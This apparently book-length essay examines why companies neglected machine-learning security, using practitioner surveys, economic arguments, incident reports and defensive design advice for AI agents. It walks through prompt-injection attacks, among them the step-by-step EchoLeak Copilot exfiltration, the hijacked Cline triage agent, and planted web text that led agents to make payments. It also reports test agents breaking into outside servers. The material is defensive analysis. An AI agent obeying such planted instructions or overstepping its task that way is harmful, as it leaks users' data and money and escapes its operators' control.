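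Some practitioners may have been sceptical mainly of the attacks that academics chose to study. Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022), in *Ares*, argue that most research fails to motivate practitioners because it assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the network and its defence, which only an insider would have. Transfer attacks and published weights make this assumption more realistic than it sounds. When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt each organisation most, ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft and two chose adversarial examples, which most academic work had focused on.

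### Whose job is it?

A company can't weigh a risk its staff have never heard of. In *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed 83 practitioners between July and October 2020 and described four attacks: evasion, poisoning, impersonation and model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's answers. Although 65% of participants called securing their models important or very important, 24% had never heard of any of the four attacks.

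The true level of awareness may have been even lower. Participants were unpaid and the survey's introduction mentioned security, so it probably attracted people already interested in it. Only 94 of the 1,471 people who opened the survey finished it, and the researchers then removed 11 students. Most of the remaining participants worked in Europe, and 59% had only one to three years' experience, so they don't represent the whole profession.

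The interviews found similar gaps. Only five of the 28 organisations in Siva Kumar's study said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their systems (the paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 of 28). Ten of the 28 were in cybersecurity, so typical companies were probably less prepared. In Mink's study, nearly half of the participants didn't know about these attacks, and only one had put a defence in place.

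People who had heard of the attacks often misunderstood them. One participant in Mink's study sold access to models through a public interface. An attacker could send adversarial examples through that interface like any other customer, but the participant thought the attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems. Bieringer and colleagues heard similar confusion. One participant, for example, began to discuss evasion and ended up talking about access keys. Someone who thinks this way may conclude that passwords and firewalls already protect the model.

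Many practitioners also assumed that security was somebody else's job. In Siva Kumar's study, security analysts often expected TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras, popular free software for building neural networks, to include protection against attacks on models. They may have been thinking of ordinary software, where widely used libraries from large companies have usually been thoroughly tested for security. But a network built with a bug-free library can still be vulnerable, because the weakness lies in what the network learns from its data.

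Others left security to someone else, such as the company that ran their models. Ten of the 28 organisations bought machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. A participant in Boenisch's survey trained models on Google's and Amazon's services and hoped that "their default security support is enough". Four of Bieringer's 15 participants passed responsibility to another team or to their clients. When Mink and colleagues asked a data engineer about defences, the engineer replied, "It's not my problem, actually".

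Relying on a supplier is partly sensible, since the supplier may be the only one who can retrain the model. But the supplier may not know what data a customer adds or what the customer's system does with the model's answers. The customer's security team may not know either. One manager in Mink's study described the machine learning and security teams as living in different worlds and said they had never worked on a project together. Boenisch and colleagues found that some companies of every size had nobody responsible for securing their models.

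This evidence is fairly consistent across studies, but it doesn't show that ignorance causes neglect. The ignorance could also result from neglect. Mink and colleagues found that practitioners mostly learned what their projects, employers and courses required, which almost never included attacks on models. An employer that considered the threat serious could train its staff or hire specialists.

How much people know about security also seems to have little to do with how important they consider it. In Boenisch's survey, the correlation between the two was only 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Lack of knowledge probably prolongs the neglect, but companies' low expectations of attack better explain why they didn't try to learn more.

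### What can people measure?

Researchers can quickly show that a model is more accurate than earlier ones by testing it on a benchmark. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, describe a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric for comparing models on a task. If a new classifier correctly labels 96% of a fixed set of test images and its predecessor labeled 95%, anyone with both models can check the improvement. Old scores remain valid, so researchers can also compare the new model with earlier models tested on the same images.

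A security result can be overturned when someone finds a better attack. The language-model defence MetaSecAlign, for example, stopped 98% of a fixed list of attacks but only 4% of adaptive ones. A researcher who spends a year on a defence is therefore more likely to see the result overturned than one who spends it on accuracy.

Companies face the same uncertainty when deciding whether to buy a defence. Suppose p is 10% and L is $2 million. A defence that stops 98% of attacks would save the company $196,000 a year on average, but one that stops 4% would save only $8,000. If the supplier has tested the defence only against old attacks, the buyer can't tell which figure is closer. Anderson and Moore, who study the economics of security, write that "risks cannot be managed better until they can be measured better".

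Company practice gives some direct evidence for this explanation. Almost everyone in Mink's study had automatic tests for accuracy or similar scores, since training a model requires them. Only one of the 21 had deliberately tested a model for weaknesses to attack. Another encouraged colleagues to try any input they liked and promised a treat to whoever broke the model. This shows an interest in failures, but people typing in odd inputs are unlikely to find the precise changes that a gradient attack computes.

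Accuracy scores have flaws too. LaCroix and Luccioni cite research that found that an average of 3.3% of the labels were wrong in some of the most widely used datasets. A perfect classifier would score only 96.7% on a test set with that many errors, so an increase from 97% to 98% could mean that a model had learned to reproduce labeling mistakes. Researchers kept using such datasets, which suggests that a convenient score can remain popular even when it isn't very accurate.

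LaCroix and Luccioni wrote about ethics, so their work supports the explanation only indirectly. They write that developers of most new language-processing algorithms didn't test them for bias. Standard performance scores leave out both bias and resistance to attack.

The lack of a number for comparing security may not be the main obstacle. RobustBench has ranked defended image classifiers since 2020, yet people who propose an ordinary classifier still usually leave its security to other researchers. But a fixed security benchmark only partly solves the comparison problem, because developers can tune a defence to the attacks in the test.

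Boenisch's survey also gives little support to the idea that competition over benchmarks makes academics overlook security. The researchers expected security awareness to differ between academia and industry, because academics usually try to beat a benchmark while companies work towards a set performance target. Average awareness was slightly higher in industry, but the difference was small, and many participants worked in more than one field.

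### Does the market reward insecurity?

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecure software is due to perverse incentives at least as much as to a lack of technical measures. A company may know how to make its product safer but earn more by not doing so.

One such incentive is the advantage of reaching the market first. Software is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, customers find it hard to switch, and a product with many users attracts more. In a passage reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), Anderson and Tyler Moore conclude that it can be perfectly rational to "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A company that sells an operating system also needs other developers to write programs for it, and strict security makes that harder.

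Only some of this applies to AI developers. Training a leading model is very expensive, which creates pressure to win customers quickly. But each answer from a large model also costs money to produce, and customers who use the model through a simple interface can often switch to a competitor with modest changes. An agent with access to a company's files and email is harder to replace, so the incentive to enter the market early may grow as businesses rely more on agents.

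Microsoft's history shows that such priorities can change. In July 2001 the CodeRed worm exploited a single-line error in the company's web server software. The following January, according to Siva Kumar and colleagues, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs, and it later created a standard process for writing secure software. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, though such counts also depend on how hard people look for them. The episode fits Anderson's account of companies that sell first and fix later. The explanation that companies expect few attacks fits at least as well, because Microsoft's experience of attacks was mainly what had changed by 2002.

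Companies also have less reason to prevent losses that fall on other people. Anderson and Moore compare an insecure computer to air pollution, because its owner doesn't bear the full cost of connecting it to the internet. The economist Hal Varian argued in 2000 that a consumer might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping her own hard disk, but not to stop it from using her computer to attack a wealthy corporation.

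If a company bears only a share s of the loss, a defence pays for itself when

s × p × r × L > C.

Suppose that p and r are both one half and L is $2 million. The defence then prevents an average loss of $500,000 a year, so buying it for $200,000 benefits society. But a developer that bears 10% of the loss saves only $50,000 and has no financial reason to buy it. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant forward someone's private messages, for example, the user suffers immediately, but the developer loses money only if customers leave or somebody makes it pay.

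### Is AI a market for lemons?

Anderson also used a model that the economist George Akerlof published in 1970. Akerlof considered a market for used cars in which sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't. Suppose half the cars are good. Buyers would pay $10,000 for a good car and $4,000 for a lemon, and owners would sell them for $8,000 and $3,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000. That is too little for the owners of good cars, so they leave the market. Buyers realise that only lemons are left, and the price falls to $4,000. The good cars remain unsold even though buyers value them more than their owners do.

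A developer that spends more on security may be unable to charge for it. A customer can try out a model's writing or programming in an afternoon, but can't easily check whether it would resist a determined attacker. A careless developer can therefore make the same promises as a careful one and charge less.

But the model assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that sellers of security are as ill-informed as buyers, and calls this a market for silver bullets. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. Many inventors of defences for AI models that were later broken sincerely believed their own results, which supports this objection. Still, the developer of a large model can run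 private tests and study failed attacks, so it usually knows more about the model's weaknesses than its customers do.

Sellers can also avoid a market for lemons by showing that their product is good. Used-car dealers offer guarantees, and AI developers can publish test results, as Anthropic did when it compared Claude Opus 5 with competitors' models. Customers renew subscriptions, so a reputation for security is worth more to an AI developer than to someone selling a single car. These signals are unreliable because current tests disagree so much, but they make AI a less extreme case than Akerlof's used cars.

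There is little direct evidence about what AI customers want. In Bieringer's study, 13 of the 14 people who answered the question said performance was a company goal, but only six said security was. Participants in Mink's study said that clients or managers often set a project's requirements, and doubted that these clients or managers knew or cared about attacks on models. One participant, who built financial models, said accuracy mattered so much to the bank that the security staff would have to adapt. Another thought clients would accept lower accuracy if an attack could ruin the whole project.

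Companies do respond when customers ask for security. A third participant had taken courses in data protection to convince large clients. However, Mink and colleagues recruited through a website for freelancers, so their participants may have been unusually dependent on clients' wishes. None of these studies tested whether customers would pay more for a model that resists attacks, so the market explanation rests mostly on theory and on experience with other software.

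### Have priorities changed?

The interviews and surveys were published between 2020 and 2023 and mostly describe companies that used machine learning for tasks such as forecasting sales or classifying images. They are good evidence about that period but a poor guide to companies that now let language models read email and use software.

Newer studies add little. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, report that professionals with a security background were more concerned about attacks on models, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. But they surveyed only 12 people, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Ten of the 12 had worked with machine learning, so the study could hardly have detected an effect of that experience. The links with security education and security work,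 with p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, would also lose statistical significance under a standard correction for running six tests.

In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) writes that developers still often overlook security in favour of functionality. Appel drew this conclusion from a review of existing research, including Boenisch's 2020 survey, so it doesn't show that companies still did this in 2025.

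If companies neglected security mainly because they expected few attacks, AI agents should lead them to give it higher priority. It was reasonable to doubt that anyone would gain much by fooling a medical model at a small start-up. An attacker who fools an agent that can make payments could steal money, so both the probability of an attack and the possible loss are higher.

Large developers seem to be giving security more attention. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish results on prompt injection, and in August 2026 Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That would be a substantial commitment, but we can infer little from it about how many people work on making models harder to fool. A company's security staff also protect servers, employees' accounts, customers' data and the model's weights, and reliability work includes keeping the service running.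 An AI company could greatly improve all of these and still sell a model that follows instructions hidden in an email.

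## How much harm have attacks done outside the laboratory?

Attacks on learned systems have caused little confirmed harm compared with the number of attacks researchers have demonstrated. Spammers and malware authors have evaded filters for decades, but mostly with simple tricks. Prompt injection has caused few confirmed losses, although attackers now plant instructions on live websites. In February 2026, attackers probably used prompt injection to tamper with a popular programming tool.

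### Who needs an invisible change?

Much of the research on image classifiers assumes that the attacker may make only a tiny change to a picture. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, reviewed more than fifty papers on defences. In nearly all of them, the attacker received a randomly chosen input and could change it only within a fixed limit. The team, which included Ian Goodfellow, a co-inventor of the fast gradient sign method, then looked for a real product, service or system where those rules made sense.

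| What the attacker has to preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given input | None found |
| The content of a given input | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, which has to get past a copyright filter |
| An appearance that doesn't arouse suspicion | A disguise that fools a face recognition camera while guards are watching |
| A message or function | Spam that still advertises something, or malware that still runs |
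| Nothing | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The attackers in the last four rows have much more freedom than the budget allows. Viewers of a pirated boxing match will put up with cropping or a wide border, and some pirates film a television screen. A malware author can rewrite the whole program and has no reason to make small changes to a randomly chosen one.

Stop signs were a popular example in papers about driverless cars. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle and against every model, whereas a subtle pattern on the sign takes expertise to design and may not fool the car's network. A safe car also has to cope with missing signs, because the wind sometimes blows them over. So it is not obvious that a carmaker should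 accept more errors on ordinary signs to gain resistance to tiny changes.

This is a strong argument against using the 8/255 budget to model real attackers, but a much weaker one against security research in general. Gilmer and colleagues didn't intend it as an argument against security research, since they wanted researchers to study spammers and pirates more. The 2026 attacks on vision-language models also come close to the missing example in the first row, because the attacker has to mislead a person who can see the picture.

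### What attackers do instead

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that companies had therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples, which human experts had to check. The researchers found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

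The team also released 100 phishing pages that the detector had trouble with. Two researchers tried to work out how each page had evaded it. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reports, for example, that thirteen pages had no visible logo and three used masking. Nobody could confirm that the attackers had intended these tricks.

This sample could easily have missed gradient attacks, because it consisted of pages the detector was unsure about. A gradient attack often leaves a model confident in its wrong answer, so the company might never have sent such a page to an expert. In their 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)", which is more cautious than the paper's title.

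Their other evidence concerns the effort an attack takes. A spammer on Facebook has to get past several layers of detection, each of which combines machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attempts to send huge numbers of queries. The system also doesn't respond instantly, so an attacker can't easily learn from its answers.

In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Most research measures an attacker's effort in queries, which would make the winners' attack look easier even if it took them far longer. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending models at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three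 gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

Later work repeats the claim without adding much evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for this. Attackers may not need gradients, however. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could instead make random changes to a file and keep whichever worked best, though the study assumes that the rest of the attack would work in a similar way.

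### What practitioners report

A search of public incidents misses those that companies don't disclose. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues therefore asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and eight of them had seen it happen more than four times. But most of the incidents they described were not clearly attacks on a model.

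| What the respondent described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to the model | 6 |
| Another conventional attack, such as stealing computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Even the first five were not all clearly attacks. Two of the evasion cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The other three were job applicants who gamed a recruitment system, a vague report of retraining that produced false outputs, and one clear case of sabotage. The saboteurs were workers at a partner company who labelled training data. They felt threatened by automation, and either delayed the work or spoiled the labels.

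About 2% of the respondents had seen an attack on a model if only these three count, and 14% had if every report counts except the four conventional attacks. The respondents came from the researchers' own contacts and from online communities, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole industry.

Before mentioning any particular attack, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents what they feared. They classified 52 of the concerns as about data, such as leaks or difficulty sharing it safely, and 35 as conventional security problems. Only 21 were about attacks on machine learning, and respondents named poisoning seven times and evasion three times. About half of the respondents thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely, and 17.2% thought it likely.

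Some of the fears were not well informed. Some respondents were highly concerned about an attack the researchers had invented, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. On average, though, respondents rated it as less relevant than the real attacks.

### Why incidents go unrecorded

People may not recognise an attack when they see one. One respondent described users who tried different comments to learn what would trigger a spam filter and then shared their findings. This is evasion by trial and error, but the respondent mentioned it only in answer to a later question about membership inference, so it isn't among the 24 reports.

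Victims may also not notice an attack. When a filter lets through a message designed to fool it, the record looks the same as if the filter had made an ordinary mistake. Even conventional break-ins can go unnoticed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when Anthropic told organisations in July 2026 that its models had broken into their systems during tests, two of them had not detected the break-ins.

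Backdoors are probably the hardest to find. The same review found no public case in which investigators had confirmed a learned backdoor in a released model. Criminals have uploaded harmful model files to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and the security company JFrog reported about 100 of them. But these contained ordinary malicious code, which runs when someone loads the file and doesn't depend on anything the model has learned.

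### EchoLeak, a flaw without a known victim

EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a commercial AI system. It needed no click from the victim:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like a normal business request but contains instructions for Copilot.
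2. The employee later asks Copilot about something confidential, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and includes an image in its answer. The image's web address contains the confidential text.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the text to the attacker.

Microsoft had defences against several of these steps, including a classifier for prompt injections and a filter for outside links. The company Aim Security found a way around each defence and reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published a notice on 11 June.

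The notice, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists "No" for whether anyone had exploited it. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* also reports Microsoft's statement that there had been no attacks. EchoLeak therefore shows only that an outsider could have stolen company data. A lack of user complaints would prove little by itself, because the email also told Copilot not to mention the email, and a victim would have seen at most a broken image.

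Many other alarming reports also describe demonstrations. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

### Cline, an attack that reached users

The best documented case from 2026 involves Cline, an AI programming assistant. Cline's developers keep its code on GitHub, where anyone can report a problem by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025, they began using an AI agent to sort these issues.

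Security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) explained in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could hijack this agent by putting instructions in an issue. The attacker could then tamper with files that Cline's release process reused, and steal the credentials for publishing new versions. Khan published his findings on 9 February, after Cline had ignored his emails. Cline fixed the flaw about 30 minutes later, according to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*.

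The fix came too late to prevent an attack on 17 February, when somebody used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline. Rizwan (2026) confirmed this for the company in *Post-mortem*. Anyone who installed the altered version also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent that can control a computer. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected, since automated systems also download such packages.

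The evidence that the attacker got in through prompt injection is strong but circumstantial. According to the timeline, the suspected attacker opened and closed several test issues on 31 January, while the agent was still vulnerable. Khan says that he tested the flaw only on a copy of the project. If the attacker got the credential through the agent, the credential must have stayed valid for at least eight days after the fix. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, now lists the case, though part of the attack is still described as "suspected" in one of the headlines there.

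The known damage was limited. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cline found no other changes and no malicious behaviour, and that its extensions for popular code editors were unaffected. The attacker chose OpenClaw, a legitimate program, but could have chosen a password stealer. Khan warned that an attacker could have used the same flaw to deliver malware to millions of developers.

Attackers also target agents through "skills", add-ons that give an agent new abilities. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a 2026 study of 98,380 public skills, which confirmed that 157 were malicious, or about one in 630. Some stole data and others hijacked the agent. One attacker was behind more than half of the 157. The sites that hosted the malicious skills removed them all, but the study doesn't establish how many people had installed them.

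### Instructions planted on the open web

In April 2026, Google reported how often websites contain prompt injections. It searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. A program first looked for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". Many of these matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. Google then used its Gemini model to assess whether the text was out of place, and people checked the results.

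Most of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business or requests to leave the page alone. A few tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, the number would triple in a year. But Google gave only the percentage, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

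The security company Forcepoint published the results of a similar search in the same week. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that it described ten injections on live sites, one of which gave complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. However, Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which suggested that some attackers were using shared tools.

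Both searches looked for familiar phrases, so they were much better at finding crude attacks than subtle ones. An injection written like an ordinary office message may contain none of those phrases. Google's search also left out most social media, and no search of public pages can find an injection sent by email. The searches found no sophisticated campaign, but this is only weak evidence that none existed.

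More organised attempts came to light in July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. In one, attackers built a fake documentation page for programmers, pushed it up the search results, and hid text in it telling AI agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other promoted a fake version of a cryptocurrency service.

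Zscaler visited the sites with its own agent, running 26 models in turn, and four of them made the $3 payment. If visiting agents used those 26 models equally often, an attacker would need about 6,500 visits to get 1,000 payments and earn $3,000. Zscaler ran the test in a sandbox, so the payments show that the scam could work but not that it earned anything. By August, criminals were also developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

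### Attacks carried out by AI

This count excludes the most dramatic AI security incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July during a test of their hacking skills. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that nobody had hijacked the agents with a prompt injection or a backdoor. OpenAI had weakened their safeguards for the test, and they broke into outside systems while trying to solve the test's challenges.

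The weaknesses they exploited were also conventional ones, such as exposed passwords and flaws in the software that processed datasets. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy would not have stopped them. Such incidents still matter indirectly, because agents that can find weaknesses on their own make every kind of attack easier, including attacks on other AI systems.

### Did low harm justify neglect?

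Many companies had good reason not to defend against tiny perturbations. An attacker had easier ways to harm a company that forecast sales or sorted its own photographs, and adversarial training would have made the company's model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Companies under constant attack did invest in protection, such as Facebook's layered spam system.

Low recorded harm is a much weaker reason for not looking for attacks than for not retraining a model to resist them. Keeping records of suspicious inputs costs far less than retraining, and without them a company can't tell whether attacks are rare or merely unnoticed.

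For AI agents, the sceptics' argument now supports spending more on security. If attackers choose the easiest method that works, they should favour prompt injection, which needs no gradients and hardly any expertise. The Cline attacker probably needed only a free account to get in. Google adds that hijacked AI systems used to be too unreliable to carry out an attacker's instructions, so past losses are weak evidence of what more capable agents could do.

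For example, if giving an agent access to outside messages raises the yearly chance of a successful attack from 1% to 10%, the same defence is worth ten times as much. Spending little on defence may still make sense for a model that receives only its owner's data and can't act on its own.

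## What should someone deploying a learned system do?

The safest approach is to assume that somebody will eventually fool the model, and to plan for that. Defences inside a model make this rarer, but none has proved reliable against attackers who adapt. The people deploying a system have more control over what surrounds the model than over the model itself. They can limit which inputs reach it and what actions its answers can trigger, and decide who can stop it.

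How much protection is worth adding depends on the system. Suppose Maya's assistant can now search her private files and send email as well as summarise her inbox. Suppose also that a factory uses an image classifier to check the metal brackets it makes. A camera photographs each bracket on the conveyor, and if the classifier finds a scratch, a mechanical arm pushes the bracket into a bin. The camera and computer sit in a locked cabinet with no internet connection.

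### Five questions to ask first

| Question | Maya's email agent | The factory's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who would gain from an attack? | Thieves, rivals, and anyone who wants to influence what she reads | Almost nobody, except perhaps a disgruntled worker |
| What can the attacker control? | Every word of the emails they send her | Nothing, without a key to the cabinet |
| What can the model reach? | Her inbox, her private files and outgoing mail | One mechanical arm |
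| Can anyone undo the harm? | Not once a private file has left | Mostly, since staff can check the bin again |
| Does the job need a learned model? | Yes for summaries, no for filing newsletters | Yes for scratches, no for measuring width |

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because if nobody would gain from an attack, or nobody hostile can influence the inputs, the remaining questions are mostly about ordinary mistakes. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) also start with who might abuse a system and what those people can do. The researchers had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, and found that crude attacks were more likely than carefully computed pixel changes and just as hard to stop.

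A model can affect everything that other software does with its answers. Evtimov and colleagues often found the weakness in the code that combined several models' outputs, and making each model more accurate would not have fixed it.

Developers can often make harm reversible. An agent can save a draft instead of sending it, move a message to a folder instead of deleting it, or schedule a payment for the next day. But nobody can take back a leaked secret, so agents that can share private data need stricter limits than agents that can only rearrange it.

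Using a fixed rule instead of a learned system can remove part of the problem. For example, a rule that files every message from a known newsletter can't follow instructions in the text, because it never interprets the text.

### How much do repeated attempts matter?

An agent that resists 99% of attacks sounds secure. But if each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

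1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so 500 attempts is a small campaign. For this reason, the software developer Simon Willison calls even 99% protection a failing grade.

Attempts are often not independent. Suppose the 1% is an average over many users' agents, of which one in a hundred always obeys a certain message and the rest never do. An attacker who sends that message 500 times to one randomly chosen user still has only a 1% chance of success, but sending it once to each of 500 users gives a 99% chance of hijacking at least one agent. In this case, the formula overstates the risk to one person but not to a company with many users.

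The formula can also understate the risk, because attackers learn from their failures. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a language model six rounds to improve each prompt injection, telling it only how often its attempts worked. The filter PIGuard had stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but the improved attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases.

A defense that lets a small share of attacks succeed can still be good enough where attempts are expensive. An attacker profits on average only if p × V is greater than c, where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, V is the value of a success, and c is the cost of an attempt. If p is 1% and V is $500, an attempt has to cost less than $5 to be profitable. That rules out most attacks that need a custom-made physical object, but no attacks by email.

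Detection helps even more. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance d of alerting the defender, who then locks the attacker out for good. However many attempts the attacker plans, the overall chance of success is at most

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If p is 1% and d is 20%, this is 4.8%. Evtimov and colleagues recommend such lockouts because attackers rarely succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew all about the model and the software around it. A lockout works well if each attempt requires a verified account. It would do little for Maya, since anyone can write to her from a new address.

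### Keeping three abilities apart

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can hide instructions in the untrusted content that direct the agent to fetch the private data and send it out. Maya's assistant has all three abilities. Removing any one of them would prevent this kind of theft, even if the model followed the attacker's instructions.

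Willison thinks outside communication is usually the easiest to remove. He welcomed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, released in 2026, which restricts the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Ordinary software enforces the restriction, so a hijacked model can't override it. The mode doesn't stop a hidden instruction from distorting ChatGPT's answer, and OpenAI's security chief concedes that it makes the product less useful.

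Finding every way data can leave a system is hard. Willison describes an assistant from Salesforce that could load images only from approved web domains. The registration of one domain had lapsed, so researchers bought it and used it to collect customer data. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Cowork could send data only to approved sites, but one of these was Anthropic's own file-storage service, where an attacker could also have an account.

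An agent can also do damage without leaking anything, for example by deleting files. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of these cases. It allows an agent to have at most two of the following properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three has to work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Cline's issue-sorting agent arguably had all three, because it read text from strangers and could alter files that the release process relied on.

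Meta gives the example of an email agent much like Maya's. Without A, the agent would read only messages from trusted senders, though a friend could still forward it a stranger's message. Without B, it would have no real private data and would be useless to her. With C restricted, it could write only to trusted recipients, or send a message only after she had checked the draft.

An agent can sometimes have all three properties at different times. Meta's example is an agent that searches the web, then permanently loses its outside connection before it opens internal systems. The order matters because the agent may already have read a malicious instruction, but by the time it reaches internal systems it can no longer send anything out.

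Neither Willison nor Meta measured how many tasks a restricted agent fails to finish. Meta warns that its rule doesn't prevent less serious effects of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer.

### Least privilege

Least privilege is the old security principle of giving each program only the permissions its job requires. An agent that logs in as Maya can do everything she can. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. Maya could instead give the agent its own credential that lets it read messages and save drafts but not delete anything or change her password.

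Ma and colleagues' tests of the permission system Progent provide some evidence of how much this protects and how much it interferes with ordinary tasks. Progent reduced the success rate of their improved attacks against GPT-4o mini from 52.4% to 7.7%. On AgentDojo, whose tasks are relatively predictable, it reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack by at most 7 percentage points. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, it reduced the share GPT-4o mini completed from 46.7% to 6.7%.

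Permissions therefore suit jobs whose steps somebody can list in advance. They also work better than text filters when the user's request is vague. Some AgentDojo users ask the agent to do whatever a to-do list on a website says, so the attacker's text can pass for another item on the list. On GPT-4o mini, the improved attacks beat PIGuard in 54.2% of these vague cases, compared with 17.3% of cases where the user had spelled out the whole task. With Progent, the rates were 8.3% and 3.1%. The percentages for the vague cases are rough because there were only 24 of them.

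The main gap is that a system can misuse an action it is permitted to take. For example, an agent allowed to pay bills can still pay the wrong account. A spending limit or a list of known payees reduces the loss, and neither depends on the model's judgement.

### Human approval

If Maya has to approve each action, a hijacked agent can't send out her files unless she lets it. But people stop reading requests when they see too many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

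An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a programming session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses a separate classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

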